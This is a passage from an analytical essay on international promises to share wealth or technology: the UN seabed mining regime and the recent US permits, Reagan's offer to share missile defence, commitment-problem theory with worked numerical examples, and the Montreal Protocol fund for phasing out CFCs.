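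1. The company found a member state to sponsor it, paid $500,000, and proposed an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value, with its survey data. The Authority chose one half to keep. Because the company did not know which half it would lose, it had no reason to make one of them poor.
2. The Enterprise, or a developing country, worked the reserved half. Member states would pay for the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.
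3. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable equipment and know-how on the open market, the company had to sell it its own on "fair and reasonable commercial terms and conditions". This duty lasted until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, and it also covered developing countries that planned to work a reserved site.
4. The Authority capped output for up to 25 years. Beyond an initial allowance, seabed mines could supply only 60 per cent of the growth in world demand for nickel. If demand grew by 20,000 tonnes in a year, they could add 12,000.
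5. The company paid the Authority, which would first cover its own expenses. It could then support the Enterprise, compensate developing countries whose mines on land had lost business, and share what was left. The convention left the formula for sharing to later rules.

The cap was the oddest part, because it limited the income that everyone was to share. Its supporters were countries that exported the same metals from mines on land, including poor ones such as Zaire and Zambia and rich ones such as Canada and Australia. Zambia depended largely on copper, so it was more certain to lose from cheap seabed metal than to gain from its share of the royalties.

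### What one mine would have owed

Annex III of the convention let a miner choose between two ways of paying. The rates below come from the annex, but the mine is hypothetical. Suppose it costs $1 billion to build, including $400 million for collecting the nodules and the rest for transport and a processing plant, and sells $500 million of metal a year. The company would owe $1 million a year from the day it signed its contract, even if it produced nothing.

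Under the simpler method, the company would pay 5 per cent of the value of its metal for the first ten years of production and 12 per cent after that. For this mine, that means $25 million a year at first and $60 million a year later.

The other method combined a smaller charge on sales with a share of profits. The charge was 2 per cent until the company had recovered its investment with interest, and normally 4 per cent afterwards. The Authority's share of the profits rose in bands, like an income tax:

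| Yearly return on the money invested in the mining stage | Authority's share before the company recovers its investment | Authority's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The part below 10 per cent | 35 per cent | 40 per cent |
| The part from 10 to 20 per cent | 42.5 per cent | 50 per cent |
| The part above 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 70 per cent |

Under the annex, the Authority took a share only of profit from the mining stage. If that stage accounted for 40 per cent of construction costs, as here, it was assumed to earn 40 per cent of the profit. Suppose that in an early year the company has sales of $500 million, spends $250 million on running costs, including the 2 per cent charge on sales, and deducts $100 million as one of ten instalments of its construction costs. Its profit is $150 million, of which $60 million counts as mining profit. That is a 15 per cent return on the $400 million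 cost of building the mining stage. The Authority takes 35 per cent of the first $40 million ($14 million) and 42.5 per cent of the remaining $20 million ($8.5 million). With the $10 million charge on sales, the company owes $32.5 million.

By the eleventh year, the instalments have ended and the charge has doubled to $20 million, so the profit is $240 million. The Authority shares in $96 million of that profit, taking $16 million from the lowest band, $20 million from the middle band and $11.2 million from the top band. With the charge, it receives $67.2 million in total.

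These sums were large for a company but small for the recipients. In the early 1980s, $32.5 million a year came to about one cent for each person in the developing world, before deducting the Authority's staff costs. Producing the $5 billion that Pardo had spoken of would have taken more than 150 mines paying that amount, yet about twenty mines of the size companies were then planning would have met the whole world's demand for nickel. So even if the technology had worked and every government had kept its word, nodules could not have produced income on the scale that first drew poorer countries to the idea.

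### The American refusal

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, when the text was nearly finished, and ordered a review. In January 1982 he objected to its compulsory sales of technology and its limits on production. He wanted American influence in the Authority to match American interests, and assured access for qualified companies. He also objected to the review conference, which would meet fifteen years after commercial mining began. If the conference reached no agreement within five years, three-quarters of the member states could amend the mining rules for everyone, and an amendment could bind the United States without the Senate's approval.

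The conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted against, for reasons unrelated to mining. Britain and West Germany abstained and later declined to sign.

If the wealth was so distant, Washington must have had other reasons to fight so hard over the terms. The fight was partly about other negotiations. During the same years, developing countries were campaigning for a New International Economic Order, which would have changed the rules on trade, raw materials and technology in their favour. Nandan and colleagues report that the United States and other industrialised countries wanted to take the same position on access to resources and technology transfer in all these talks. The precedent therefore mattered more than the nodules, and a government could have reason to refuse the seabed terms even if it didn't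 expect to earn much from the seabed.

The leading countries had prepared an alternative. In 1980 Congress passed a seabed mining law that was explicitly temporary, claimed no sovereignty over the seabed, and barred commercial mining before 1988. West Germany, Britain, France, Japan and the Soviet Union enacted their own laws by 1982, and in 1984 eight Western governments agreed not to license overlapping sites.

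Congress even provided for sharing the wealth, by taxing one-fifth of the metal's value at 3.75 per cent, with the money to go into a fund for payments under a future treaty. The hypothetical mine would have owed $3.75 million a year, about a seventh of the lowest charge under Annex III. The tax expired in 1990 without raising anything.

### What the 1994 Agreement took out

Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, then UN Secretary-General, opened new consultations in 1990, and governments adopted the resulting agreement in July 1994. Although they called it an agreement to implement Part XI, the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

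| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the Enterprise | Member states pay for its first mine. | Member states owe it nothing. It starts with joint ventures, and the Authority's staff do its work until then. |
| Reserved sites | The Enterprise or a developing country works them. | The company that gave up a site has first refusal on a joint venture there. If the Enterprise makes no plan within 15 years, the company may apply for the site, but must offer the Enterprise a partnership. |
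| Technology | Miners must sell it if the Enterprise cannot buy it elsewhere. | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures, and governments promise to cooperate. |
| Output | A cap tied to demand for nickel | No cap, and no subsidies beyond what trade rules allow |
| Payments | Fixed rates, and $1 million a year from the date of the contract | No rates. Payments must resemble those for mining on land, and the yearly fee starts with production. |
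| Help for poor countries that mine on land | Compensation or other assistance | A fund that can draw only on miners' payments left after the Authority's expenses, and on donations |
| Decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus of the Authority's 36-member Council, depending on the subject | Consensus if possible, then two-thirds, but small groups of states can block |
| Changing the rules | After a review conference, three-quarters of members can bind the rest. | No such conference |

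The 1994 Agreement's voting rule shifted a good deal of power to small groups of states. It divides the Council into chambers, three of which have only four seats each. One is for large consumers of the metals, one for large investors in seabed mining and one for exporters. Three of the four states in any of these chambers can block a substantive decision that goes to a vote. Rejecting a mine that the Authority's technical commission has recommended takes two-thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, so two states that support the mine can save it if they sit in the same chamber of four. The consumers' chamber also reserves a seat for the country that had the largest economy when the convention took effect in November 1994, which was the United States. It sat on the Council as a provisional member until 1998, when it lost its place because it had not ratified the convention.

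Existing investors also got easier entry. A company from a country that had stayed outside would pass the financial and technical test for an exploration contract if its sponsor certified that it had already spent $30 million on research and exploration.

The common heritage principle survived, along with the ban on national claims, the rule of two sites and the duty to share benefits fairly. Governments had removed most provisions containing a number or a firm duty. Satya Nandan and colleagues describe the result as a payment system that is fair to miners and may benefit the world. Nandan, who chaired the group that negotiated it and became the Authority's first Secretary-General, knew the subject well but had reason to defend the outcome. The royalty is still unsettled. One proposal would take roughly 2 per cent of the metal's value at first and 6 per cent later. For the invented mine,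 that would be $10 million a year and then $30 million. African governments have called rates of this kind much too low.

Poorer states had practical reasons to accept the 1994 Agreement. The convention had received its sixtieth ratification in November 1993, nearly all of them from developing countries, and would therefore take effect a year later whether or not rich countries joined. Without them, the members would have to pay for the Authority and the Enterprise themselves. Poorer states also valued the rest of the convention, above all the 200-mile zones, and wanted the maritime powers bound by it. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and many governments that once favoured state-run industry were selling their own. Because no mine was in sight, poorer states gave up little that could be measured by making the concessions. The General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with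 seven abstentions.

One can also see the seabed bargain as a promise that the stronger side rewrote once the other had lost its leverage. Nearly all the concessions favored the stronger side. They brought Germany, Japan, France and Britain into the treaty within about three years, but not the United States, whose objections had shaped most of them.

Governments tried the same principle in space. The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon's resources a common heritage and commits its parties to set rules for sharing them when mining is about to become feasible. Fewer than twenty states have ratified it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

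### Why nobody mined

In the 1970s, mining firms from North America, Europe and Japan formed several consortia to try to mine the seabed, and in 1978 one of them raised about 800 tonnes of nodules from a depth of some 5,000 metres. Some of the excitement about seabed mining in those years came from a CIA cover story. Newspapers described the *Glomar Explorer* as Howard Hughes's nodule-mining ship, but the CIA had paid for it to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

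A recession in the early 1980s then reduced demand for metals, and for most of the next two decades nickel and copper sold for less, after inflation, than the consortia had hoped. Meanwhile, mines on land became more productive. Like those who made early forecasts about nuclear electricity, the seabed forecasters had concentrated on how much metal there was and given too little thought to what it would cost to recover.

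Several comparisons suggest that costs and prices mattered more than the treaty. From 1988 an American company could have applied to mine under American law, with no Enterprise, no cap and no Annex III, yet none went ahead. The 1994 Agreement removed most of the terms companies disliked, and they still did not mine. In 2011 Papua New Guinea licensed Nautilus Minerals to mine metal deposits on the seabed in its own waters, where Part XI does not apply. Nautilus ran out of money and collapsed in 2019 without producing anything. The comparison is loose because its deposits were of a different kind, but the Authority could not have been the obstacle.

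Interest also rose with prices. After Chinese demand raised metal prices in the 2000s, the number of exploration contracts with the Authority grew from 8 in 2010 to about 30 a decade later. If the terms had been the main deterrent, prices should have made less difference.

The treaty itself probably also discouraged mining. A mine costs billions of dollars, and banks will not lend on a title that most of the world does not recognise. Lockheed Martin, which held the two American licences that survived from the 1980s, told senators in 2012 that it needed the convention's legal security before it could invest on that scale. The weakness of a licence from outside the system would therefore have discouraged a company even when prices were good. It seems most likely that low prices were enough to prevent mining until the 2000s and that legal doubt added to the delay afterwards.

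In the meantime, developing countries have received training places that contractors must fund, survey data on the reserved sites, and some fees in return for sponsoring companies. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. The subsidiaries explore sites that earlier applicants had given up for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The rules allow this, but a foreign company now leads the work on sites that the 1982 negotiators set aside for poorer nations.

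### The American route, 2025 and 2026

Under the 1994 Agreement, a state whose company intends to apply to mine can demand that the Council finish the mining rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must consider applications anyway. Nauru made this demand in June 2021. The Council had not finished the rules when the deadline passed in July 2023, and it did not agree on what would happen if a company applied.

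President Trump signed an order in April 2025 to speed up seabed mining permits, including permits for international waters. The Metals Company applied under the 1980 law within days. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers that law, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied for both the next day. The subsidiary raised its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico in the Pacific. Part of that area overlaps with sites that The Metals Company's other subsidiaries hold under contract from the Authority.

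The company has two American applications, which are easy to confuse:

| Area | Size | What the company wants | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA A | 65,000 sq km | Exploration licence and mining permit | NOAA found the application complete in the spring and has taken public comments. It expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify it. |
| USA B | 122,000 sq km | Exploration licence only | NOAA certified the application in May. An environmental review must follow. |

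Certification alone would not allow the company to mine. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the project, says the December decision would only move the USA A application on to an environmental review and another round of public comment. In the spring the company expected the whole process to end by March 2027, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*. That now looks optimistic. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, told an industry conference in Japan to expect a first certification of a mining application within two months and a first mining permit within twelve.

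Lawsuits could add to the delay. Two conservation groups are challenging the certification of USA B because they say NOAA withheld documents the public needed to comment on it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Other firms are following the same route, including Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which says its exploration application has passed an early check (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

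The legal argument has hardly changed since 1969. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) notes that the American government still treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. Legal 500 says that mining without the Authority arguably breaks customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. China made a similar complaint when Trump signed the order.

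The Authority has little power over the United States, which is not a member, but it has contracts with two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries. Its technical commission opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, which A&O Shearman attribute largely to the company's American applications. The subsidiaries took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court in Hamburg. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls the case the first judicial examination of the limits of the Authority's discretion.

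In July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to give the subsidiaries enough information to answer the inquiry, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). The orders were interim and did not settle whether the subsidiaries had broken their contracts.

The Nauru subsidiary's contract was due for renewal that same month, and refusing to renew it would have been the Authority's clearest way to punish the company. But under the 1994 Agreement, the Authority must extend an exploration contract if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan and could not finish for reasons beyond its control, or if the economic climate does not yet justify mining. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council extended the contract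 and again put off the mining rules.

The Authority's full membership of 172 then ended its annual session without adopting a mining code. According to blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026), members also postponed an overdue review of whether the Authority serves all humanity, but gave mining companies provisional observer status. More than 45 countries now want a moratorium until scientists understand what mining would do to ocean life.

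### Whether restraint lasted only while mining did not pay

For about forty years, mining the deep seabed was unprofitable, so no government had to choose between keeping the bargain and making money. Governments' restraint in that period is therefore weak evidence about the effect of promising to share wealth.

In 2025, fear of depending on China, which had refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt the year before, was a stronger motive for mining the seabed than profit. Nickel sold for about $15,000 a tonne when Trump signed his order, well below its 2022 average of about $26,000. Indonesia had greatly expanded production on land, and many makers of electric cars had switched to batteries that use neither nickel nor cobalt. A government that wants a supply of metal outside its rival's control may still back a mine that private investors would not build alone. Offering it a share of royalties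 does not address its concern with relative gains.

It is still unclear whether mining the nodules would be profitable. PJ Media reports that The Metals Company is still developing its commercial collecting system and has not yet secured plants to process the nodules. Promoters have advertised a value of $16 trillion, but that figure covers metals across the whole region between Hawaii and Mexico and, like Mero's estimates, leaves out the cost of raising them.

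The price was lower in a recent sale in American waters, outside the Area. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Exploration rights over unproven ground are always cheap, so little can be inferred about the best Pacific sites, but the bid suggests that buyers are not desperate to own the resource.

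Most other countries have not followed the United States. China holds more exploration contracts with the Authority than any other country and has kept its mining plans within the system, perhaps because the system gives it a title that other states must respect. The governments that want a moratorium are mainly worried about damage to the ocean, and a moratorium would also delay the shared income. Neither of these reasons for restraint, secure title or concern for the ocean, depends on the payments that Pardo hoped for.

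If NOAA issues a permit, The Metals Company will owe the Authority nothing under American law for what it mines. It will still need somewhere to process the nodules and has been looking at existing plants overseas. If it chooses one in a country that belongs to the convention, that country's government will have to decide whether to admit the minerals, since Article 137 forbids it to recognise the company's title to them.

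## The view that the promise could not be believed: Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Rich countries rewrote the seabed bargain in 1994, when poorer ones had little leverage left. A government that expects such treatment may refuse even a generous offer. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan offered to share a defence against nuclear missiles with the Soviet Union, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, told him in person that he could not take the offer seriously.

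The defence did not exist when Reagan offered to share it. He had announced the research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in March 1983. Newspapers called it "Star Wars" because it included plans for weapons in orbit that would destroy missiles in flight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower only a small ground-based defence and, on the usual reading, also banned testing space-based defences outside the laboratory.

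### Why a shield alarmed the side without one

According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev was suspicious of SDI because a leaky missile shield is of little use to a country that waits for an attack but of great use to one that strikes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union has 1,000 warheads and an American shield can stop 200. If the Soviet Union attacks with everything, 800 get through. If the United States attacks first and destroys 900 on the ground, the shield can stop the remaining 100.

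If both sides had shields but kept their missiles, each could still have gained by striking first. Reagan therefore tied sharing the technology to eliminating ballistic missiles. The shields would then guard against cheating, or against a future ruler who built missiles in secret.

### From Geneva to Reykjavik

Reagan made the offer in person when he first met Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. According to American notes of the talks, Gorbachev asked why he should trust the offer when the United States did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies.

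Reagan seems to have been sincere, since he repeated the idea where no Soviet official could hear it. After a meeting with his advisers on 12 June 1986 he issued private guidance, which the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces from White House files. He wrote that the Soviets opposed SDI because they genuinely believed that the United States wanted a first-strike advantage. To answer that fear he proposed four steps:

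1. Both sides continue their research.
2. When one side is ready to test a defence, it invites the other to watch.
3. Neither side deploys a defence until they agree to reduce ballistic missiles. Deployment and reductions then go forward together in phases.
4. Once the tests have shown that a system works, its owner shares it with the other side.

Reagan's 25 July letter to Gorbachev was more cautious. Until 1991 each side would keep to the research and testing that the ABM Treaty allowed. A side that then wanted to deploy a defence would have to offer a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. The two governments would have two years to agree on the plan, and if they failed, either could deploy after six months' notice. These periods add up to the seven and a half years that Time reported. The letter thus obliged the United States to propose sharing and to negotiate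 about it, but not to share.

At Reykjavik, on the afternoon of 11 October 1986, Reagan offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. He also recalled that the United States had offered to turn its nuclear weapons over to international control when no other country had them, and Gorbachev then moved on to his next question.

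Gorbachev answered the offer at the end of the session. According to the American notes in the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said that the United States would not give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He added that it would take a "second American Revolution" for Washington to share advanced technology, and that he did not expect one. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that the President knew what the project contained.

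The point was good in debate and had a basis in fact. In December 1981 Reagan had suspended export licences for oil and gas equipment to punish Moscow for martial law in Poland. He relaxed the measures within a year, but Soviet officials had seen how quickly an American president could cut off ordinary industrial goods.

### Doubts in Washington

Reagan's own officials had already found that sharing was hard to reconcile with American policy. His science adviser, Jay Keyworth, had suggested in December 1985 that the two countries jointly control defences in space. In July 1986, Poindexter told Reagan in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* that an interagency study had found the idea unsuitable, because joint control might let the Soviets secretly get round the defence or teach them how to defeat it.

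The study required any other sharing scheme to be consistent with American policy on technology transfer, the same policy behind Gorbachev's complaint, and to leave the defence invulnerable to countermeasures. Those conditions left very little that the United States could share. A copy complete enough for the Soviets to trust would also let their engineers look for weaknesses in the American original, while a sealed copy would leave them unsure whether Washington could switch it off. They would also have struggled to check the software, since American specialists thought the Soviet Union was years behind in information processing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' Plan Stirs Soviet Fears of U.S. Arms Superiority*.

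Reagan's advisers discussed the offer again on 10 February 1987. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, remarked that sharing had "always scared the pants off some", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, reminded the others that the United States was offering to share the benefits of SDI and not the technology, and added that eliminating ballistic missiles was the way for all the world to share those benefits. On that reading, the Soviet Union would have received no equipment, only a world without ballistic missiles, which it would have had to help create by scrapping its own.

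Reagan wanted something more generous. He suggested an international defence against any missile, with an international group to monitor the system. When Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement before going ahead, Reagan said, "Hell no!"

At the same meeting Weinberger favoured promising not to deploy defences before 1991, although Reagan had been willing at Reykjavik to wait until 1996. Weinberger argued that the United States could withdraw Reagan's proposal because the Soviets had not accepted it. He was right that a rejected offer is not binding, but only four months had passed since Reykjavik, and a promise to share defences would have to last many years before it was carried out.

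A week earlier, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), Weinberger said that there was nothing to deploy yet and that he hoped for a first deployment in 1993 or 1994. Shultz thought it would probably take longer. Yonas (2016), the programme's first chief scientist, recalls that it had few if any technical accomplishments by 1986. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, so later presidents and Congresses would have had to keep his promise.

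Later governments failed to carry out a much smaller version of Reagan's offer. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would exchange warnings of missile launches. It never opened, partly because of disputes over tax and legal liability.

### How restraint weakens the promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both and they could divide whatever they are fighting over. One of his answers is that a state may be unable to commit itself to keeping a promise. A state that is about to become stronger would like to promise not to use its new strength, because the promise might avert a war. But it will have an incentive to break the promise once it is stronger, so its opponent may prefer to fight now, while the odds are better.

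Robert Powell generalised this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that several apparently different causes of war all work through a large, rapid shift in power. Bargaining breaks down when the declining side would lose more from the shift than the two sides together would save by avoiding a fight. A slow shift is less dangerous because the stronger side can make up for it with concessions along the way.

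Fearon also considered cases in which the concession itself causes the shift in power. In 1939 Stalin demanded islands and territory near Leningrad from Finland and offered a larger area elsewhere in exchange. The Finns refused, and Fearon suggests they reasonably feared that the concession would weaken them against further demands.

A benefit-sharing offer can cause a shift of this kind. Before the bargain, the leader is willing to share because the laggard can threaten to continue its programme. Once the laggard stops, its engineers find other work, its equipment ages and the leader moves further ahead. By the time the leader is due to share the benefits, the laggard's threat to resume has lost most of its force. Even if the leader made the offer honestly, a new government may look at what it owes, see that the laggard can do little if it refuses, and ask for better terms.

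Under Reagan's offer, both sides would have given up ballistic missiles, but this would have weakened the Soviet Union more, because it relied on them more heavily and the United States had stronger bomber and cruise-missile forces. Reagan replied at Reykjavik that bombers are slow and that Soviet air defences were extensive. Still, if the United States had then kept its shield to itself, the Soviet Union would have lacked its main means of retaliation.

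### How likely payment has to be

Suppose a rival thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a race. Winning is worth 100 to it and losing is worth 10, so racing is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. The leader offers a share worth 60 if the rival stops. If the leader breaks its word, the outcome is worth minus 50 to the rival, because it has neither the share nor the means to protect itself.

If *p* is the chance that the leader pays, accepting is worth 60*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 50. This reaches 37 only if *p* is at least 87/110, about 79 per cent. The table shows how other offers change the threshold.

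| Offer | Worth to the rival if the leader pays | Worth if it does not | Lowest acceptable chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A share of 60 | 60 | −50 | 79 per cent |
| A share of 120 | 120 | −50 | 51 per cent |
| A share of 120, when the rival values the second 60 half as much as the first | 90 | −50 | 62 per cent |
| A share of 60, with 20 of it in advance | 60 | −30 | 74 per cent |

Doubling the share lowers the threshold much more than the advance does, but it costs the leader another 60. The advance costs nothing extra if the leader intended to pay anyway.

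The larger prize also helps less if each addition to the rival's wealth is worth less to it than the one before. A country's first power station may end its blackouts, while its tenth may only make electricity a little cheaper. In the third row, where the second 60 counts for half, the threshold falls to 62 per cent instead of 51. If no amount of wealth could be worth more than 80 to the rival, the threshold would never fall below 67 per cent.

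The leader is also more tempted to break a bigger promise. Suppose the rival sees a 70 per cent chance that the leader will hand over 60 but only a 50 per cent chance that it will hand over 120. The first offer is worth 27 to the rival and the second 35, so the rival still prefers to race.

Reducing the harm from a broken promise can work as well as offering a larger prize. If a safeguard raised the rival's worst outcome from minus 50 to zero, the rival would find the original share of 60 acceptable at about 62 per cent, the same threshold as in the third row.

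### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to deliver the benefit in advance, but the leader then has to trust the recipient not to take it and resume its programme. The leader can limit that risk by providing something it can stop supplying, such as fuel, but the recipient then has to trust the leader to continue. Nobody can deliver a technology that does not yet exist. Reagan also proposed the opposite order. In his account to the American public, which the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media reproduces, both countries would eliminate their missiles "and then" share the benefits.

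Instalments reduce what either side can gain by cheating at any one moment. In later work Fearon found that states can settle a dispute peacefully if they can divide a concession into slices small enough that each shifts power only a little. The method fails if the important step comes all at once. It is also weak at the end, when one side has delivered everything and the other still owes its last instalment, unless they expect to keep dealing with each other. Reagan's guidance of June 1986 called for deployment and reductions in phases. But a partial shield is more useful against a small missile force than a large one, so the middle phases might have been more dangerous than the start.

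A third party can hold the reward and release it when the recipient has done its part. This works well for money and fairly well for fuel, provided the holder can withstand pressure from both sides. As part of a prisoner exchange in September 2023, the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian money to move to accounts in Qatar for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American officials said they had an understanding with Qatar not to release the money. Reagan's international missile defence would have needed a far stronger custodian. Paul Nitze, his arms-control adviser, predicted that the Soviets would try to fill the monitoring group with people they could influence.

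A recipient can seize facilities on its own soil if the promisor defaults. The planners of 1946 relied on this when they proposed spreading atomic plants among countries. The value of this protection depends on whether the recipient can run the facilities alone, since a power station soon stops without fuel and spare parts, and a missile defence needs up-to-date software. If it can, the promisor loses its leverage, and with dual-use technology it may have given the recipient the means to break the bargain, as Canada did with the CIRUS reactor. This remedy was a poor fit for SDI, because the most promising weapons were to be in orbit and whoever controlled the software would control them.

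### Whether sharing mattered to Moscow

Gorbachev's disbelief may have made little difference, because he did not want the system Reagan was offering to share. On 11 October he said the Soviet Union would not build a strategic defence of its own and that its response to SDI would be "asymmetrical". Soviet planners had in mind cheaper measures such as decoys and extra warheads.

The final session on 12 October, for which the National Security Archive also has the American notes, supports this reading. Both sides were ready to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to halve their strategic weapons by the end of 1991. They also discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space defences to laboratories for those ten years, and Reagan refused. Reagan mentioned in passing that the United States would make its defence available, but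 Gorbachev did not pursue the offer. He objected that tests in space would help the Americans develop a system able to destroy the Soviet nuclear force. He said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan accepted the laboratory limit.

The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media notes that Soviet officials worried that tests in space could lead to weapons that attacked from space. Sharing missile defences would not have removed that fear. A promise to share them after 1996 would also have given the Soviet Union no protection before then.

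The two objections overlap, though, because a government that trusted the United States to share its defence would have had less reason to fear the tests. The demand to confine tests to laboratories is also what one would expect from Powell's argument. Gorbachev tried to keep the Americans from pulling ahead while both sides disarmed, rather than asking for a larger share or a firmer guarantee of it. That would have protected him whether or not they kept their word. The commitment problem at Reykjavik was probably real, but it concerned what the United States might do with its military power, so a more believable promise to share would not have been enough to save the talks.

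Later events fit this interpretation. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and he and Reagan signed one that December. In 1991 he signed START, which cut long-range weapons. Neither treaty promised the Soviet Union any share in missile defence. But when Moscow signed START, it declared that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty could justify leaving START. The United States left the ABM Treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, a follow-up treaty that had never come into force.

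## Three bargains of the 1990s that test the explanations

Gorbachev could dismiss Reagan's offer partly because the defence Reagan was offering to share did not yet exist. Between 1990 and 1994, governments made three bargains with more ordinary rewards, such as money, fuel and power stations. Poorer countries agreed to give up chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its soil, and North Korea froze the reactor that made its plutonium.

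The rewards in these three bargains were mostly compensation rather than a share in new wealth, so the cases test the five explanations only indirectly. They are still useful because they differ in how hostile the parties were, how soon the reward came and how easily the promisor could stop providing it.

### Money for giving up CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard coolant in refrigerators, and manufacturers also used them to make foam and clean electronics. They destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries had ten more years to comply, but China and India did not join. Few of their households owned a refrigerator yet, and if those households had later bought hundreds of millions of CFC models,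 they could have cancelled out much of the reduction in richer countries.

In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and to set up a fund for developing countries. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the fund would have as much as $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States. Of this, $160 million was firm, which is the budget the Multilateral Fund lists for 1991 to 1993, and the other $80 million depended on China and India joining the Montreal Protocol. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that Britain likewise offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

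The Fund pays only the extra cost of switching. If a refrigerator factory needs $1 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs, and the equipment saves it $200,000 in running costs, the Fund pays up to $800,000. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers on the committee that approves projects, and neither group can outvote the other.

Developing countries received money well before they had to limit their use of CFCs. They did not have to freeze that use until July 1999, by which time the Fund had paid out about $900 million, according to edie's *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs*. They then had to halve it by 2005 and end it by 2010. A clause added in London let a developing country report that it could not comply because the promised money or technology had not arrived, and the other members could not penalise it until they had considered the complaint. The recipients therefore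 kept some leverage throughout.

Both sides bargained over later payments, but within limits. Developing countries asked for $924 million for 2003 to 2005, as Katie Mantell reported for SciDev.Net, while an expert task force estimated the need at $548 million to $600 million. Governments settled on $573 million, part of which was unspent money and interest from earlier years, according to edie's *USD573 million to half CFCs in developing world*.

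The budgets for 1991 to 2005 totaled about $2.3 billion. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in *$490 Million Pledged in the Fight to Protect the Ozone Layer* (2008) that governments agreed on another $490 million at a meeting in Doha in November 2008. For 2018 to 2020 they agreed on $540 million. climatechange.ie reports that the United States was to contribute $37 million of this despite the Trump administration's hostility to environmental treaties. By 2020 the Fund had spent roughly $4 billion.

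China has been one of the largest recipients. In 2013 the Fund's committee agreed to pay it up to $385 million to stop producing hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) by 2030 and to retire idle production capacity, according to ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China’s Production of HCFCs* (2013). HCFCs destroy less ozone than CFCs, and many factories had switched to them, sometimes with the Fund's help, so the Fund has had to pay for a second conversion.

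Trade restrictions, as well as money, put pressure on China and India. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that the protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, to stop producers from moving there. A country that stayed out would have had trouble buying CFCs from members and, later, selling them refrigerators that contained CFCs. By 1995, a factory owner could see that CFCs had no future, whatever his government signed. Substitutes had turned out cheaper than many companies had feared, and some electronics makers had found that they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning.

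The trade penalties had been in the text since 1987 without bringing in China or India, which suggests that the money mattered. But the penalties began to apply only in 1990, the year of the London meeting, so the two countries may have been responding to both the penalties and the money. The penalties and the substitutes probably made restraint cheap, with the Fund covering most of the remaining cost.

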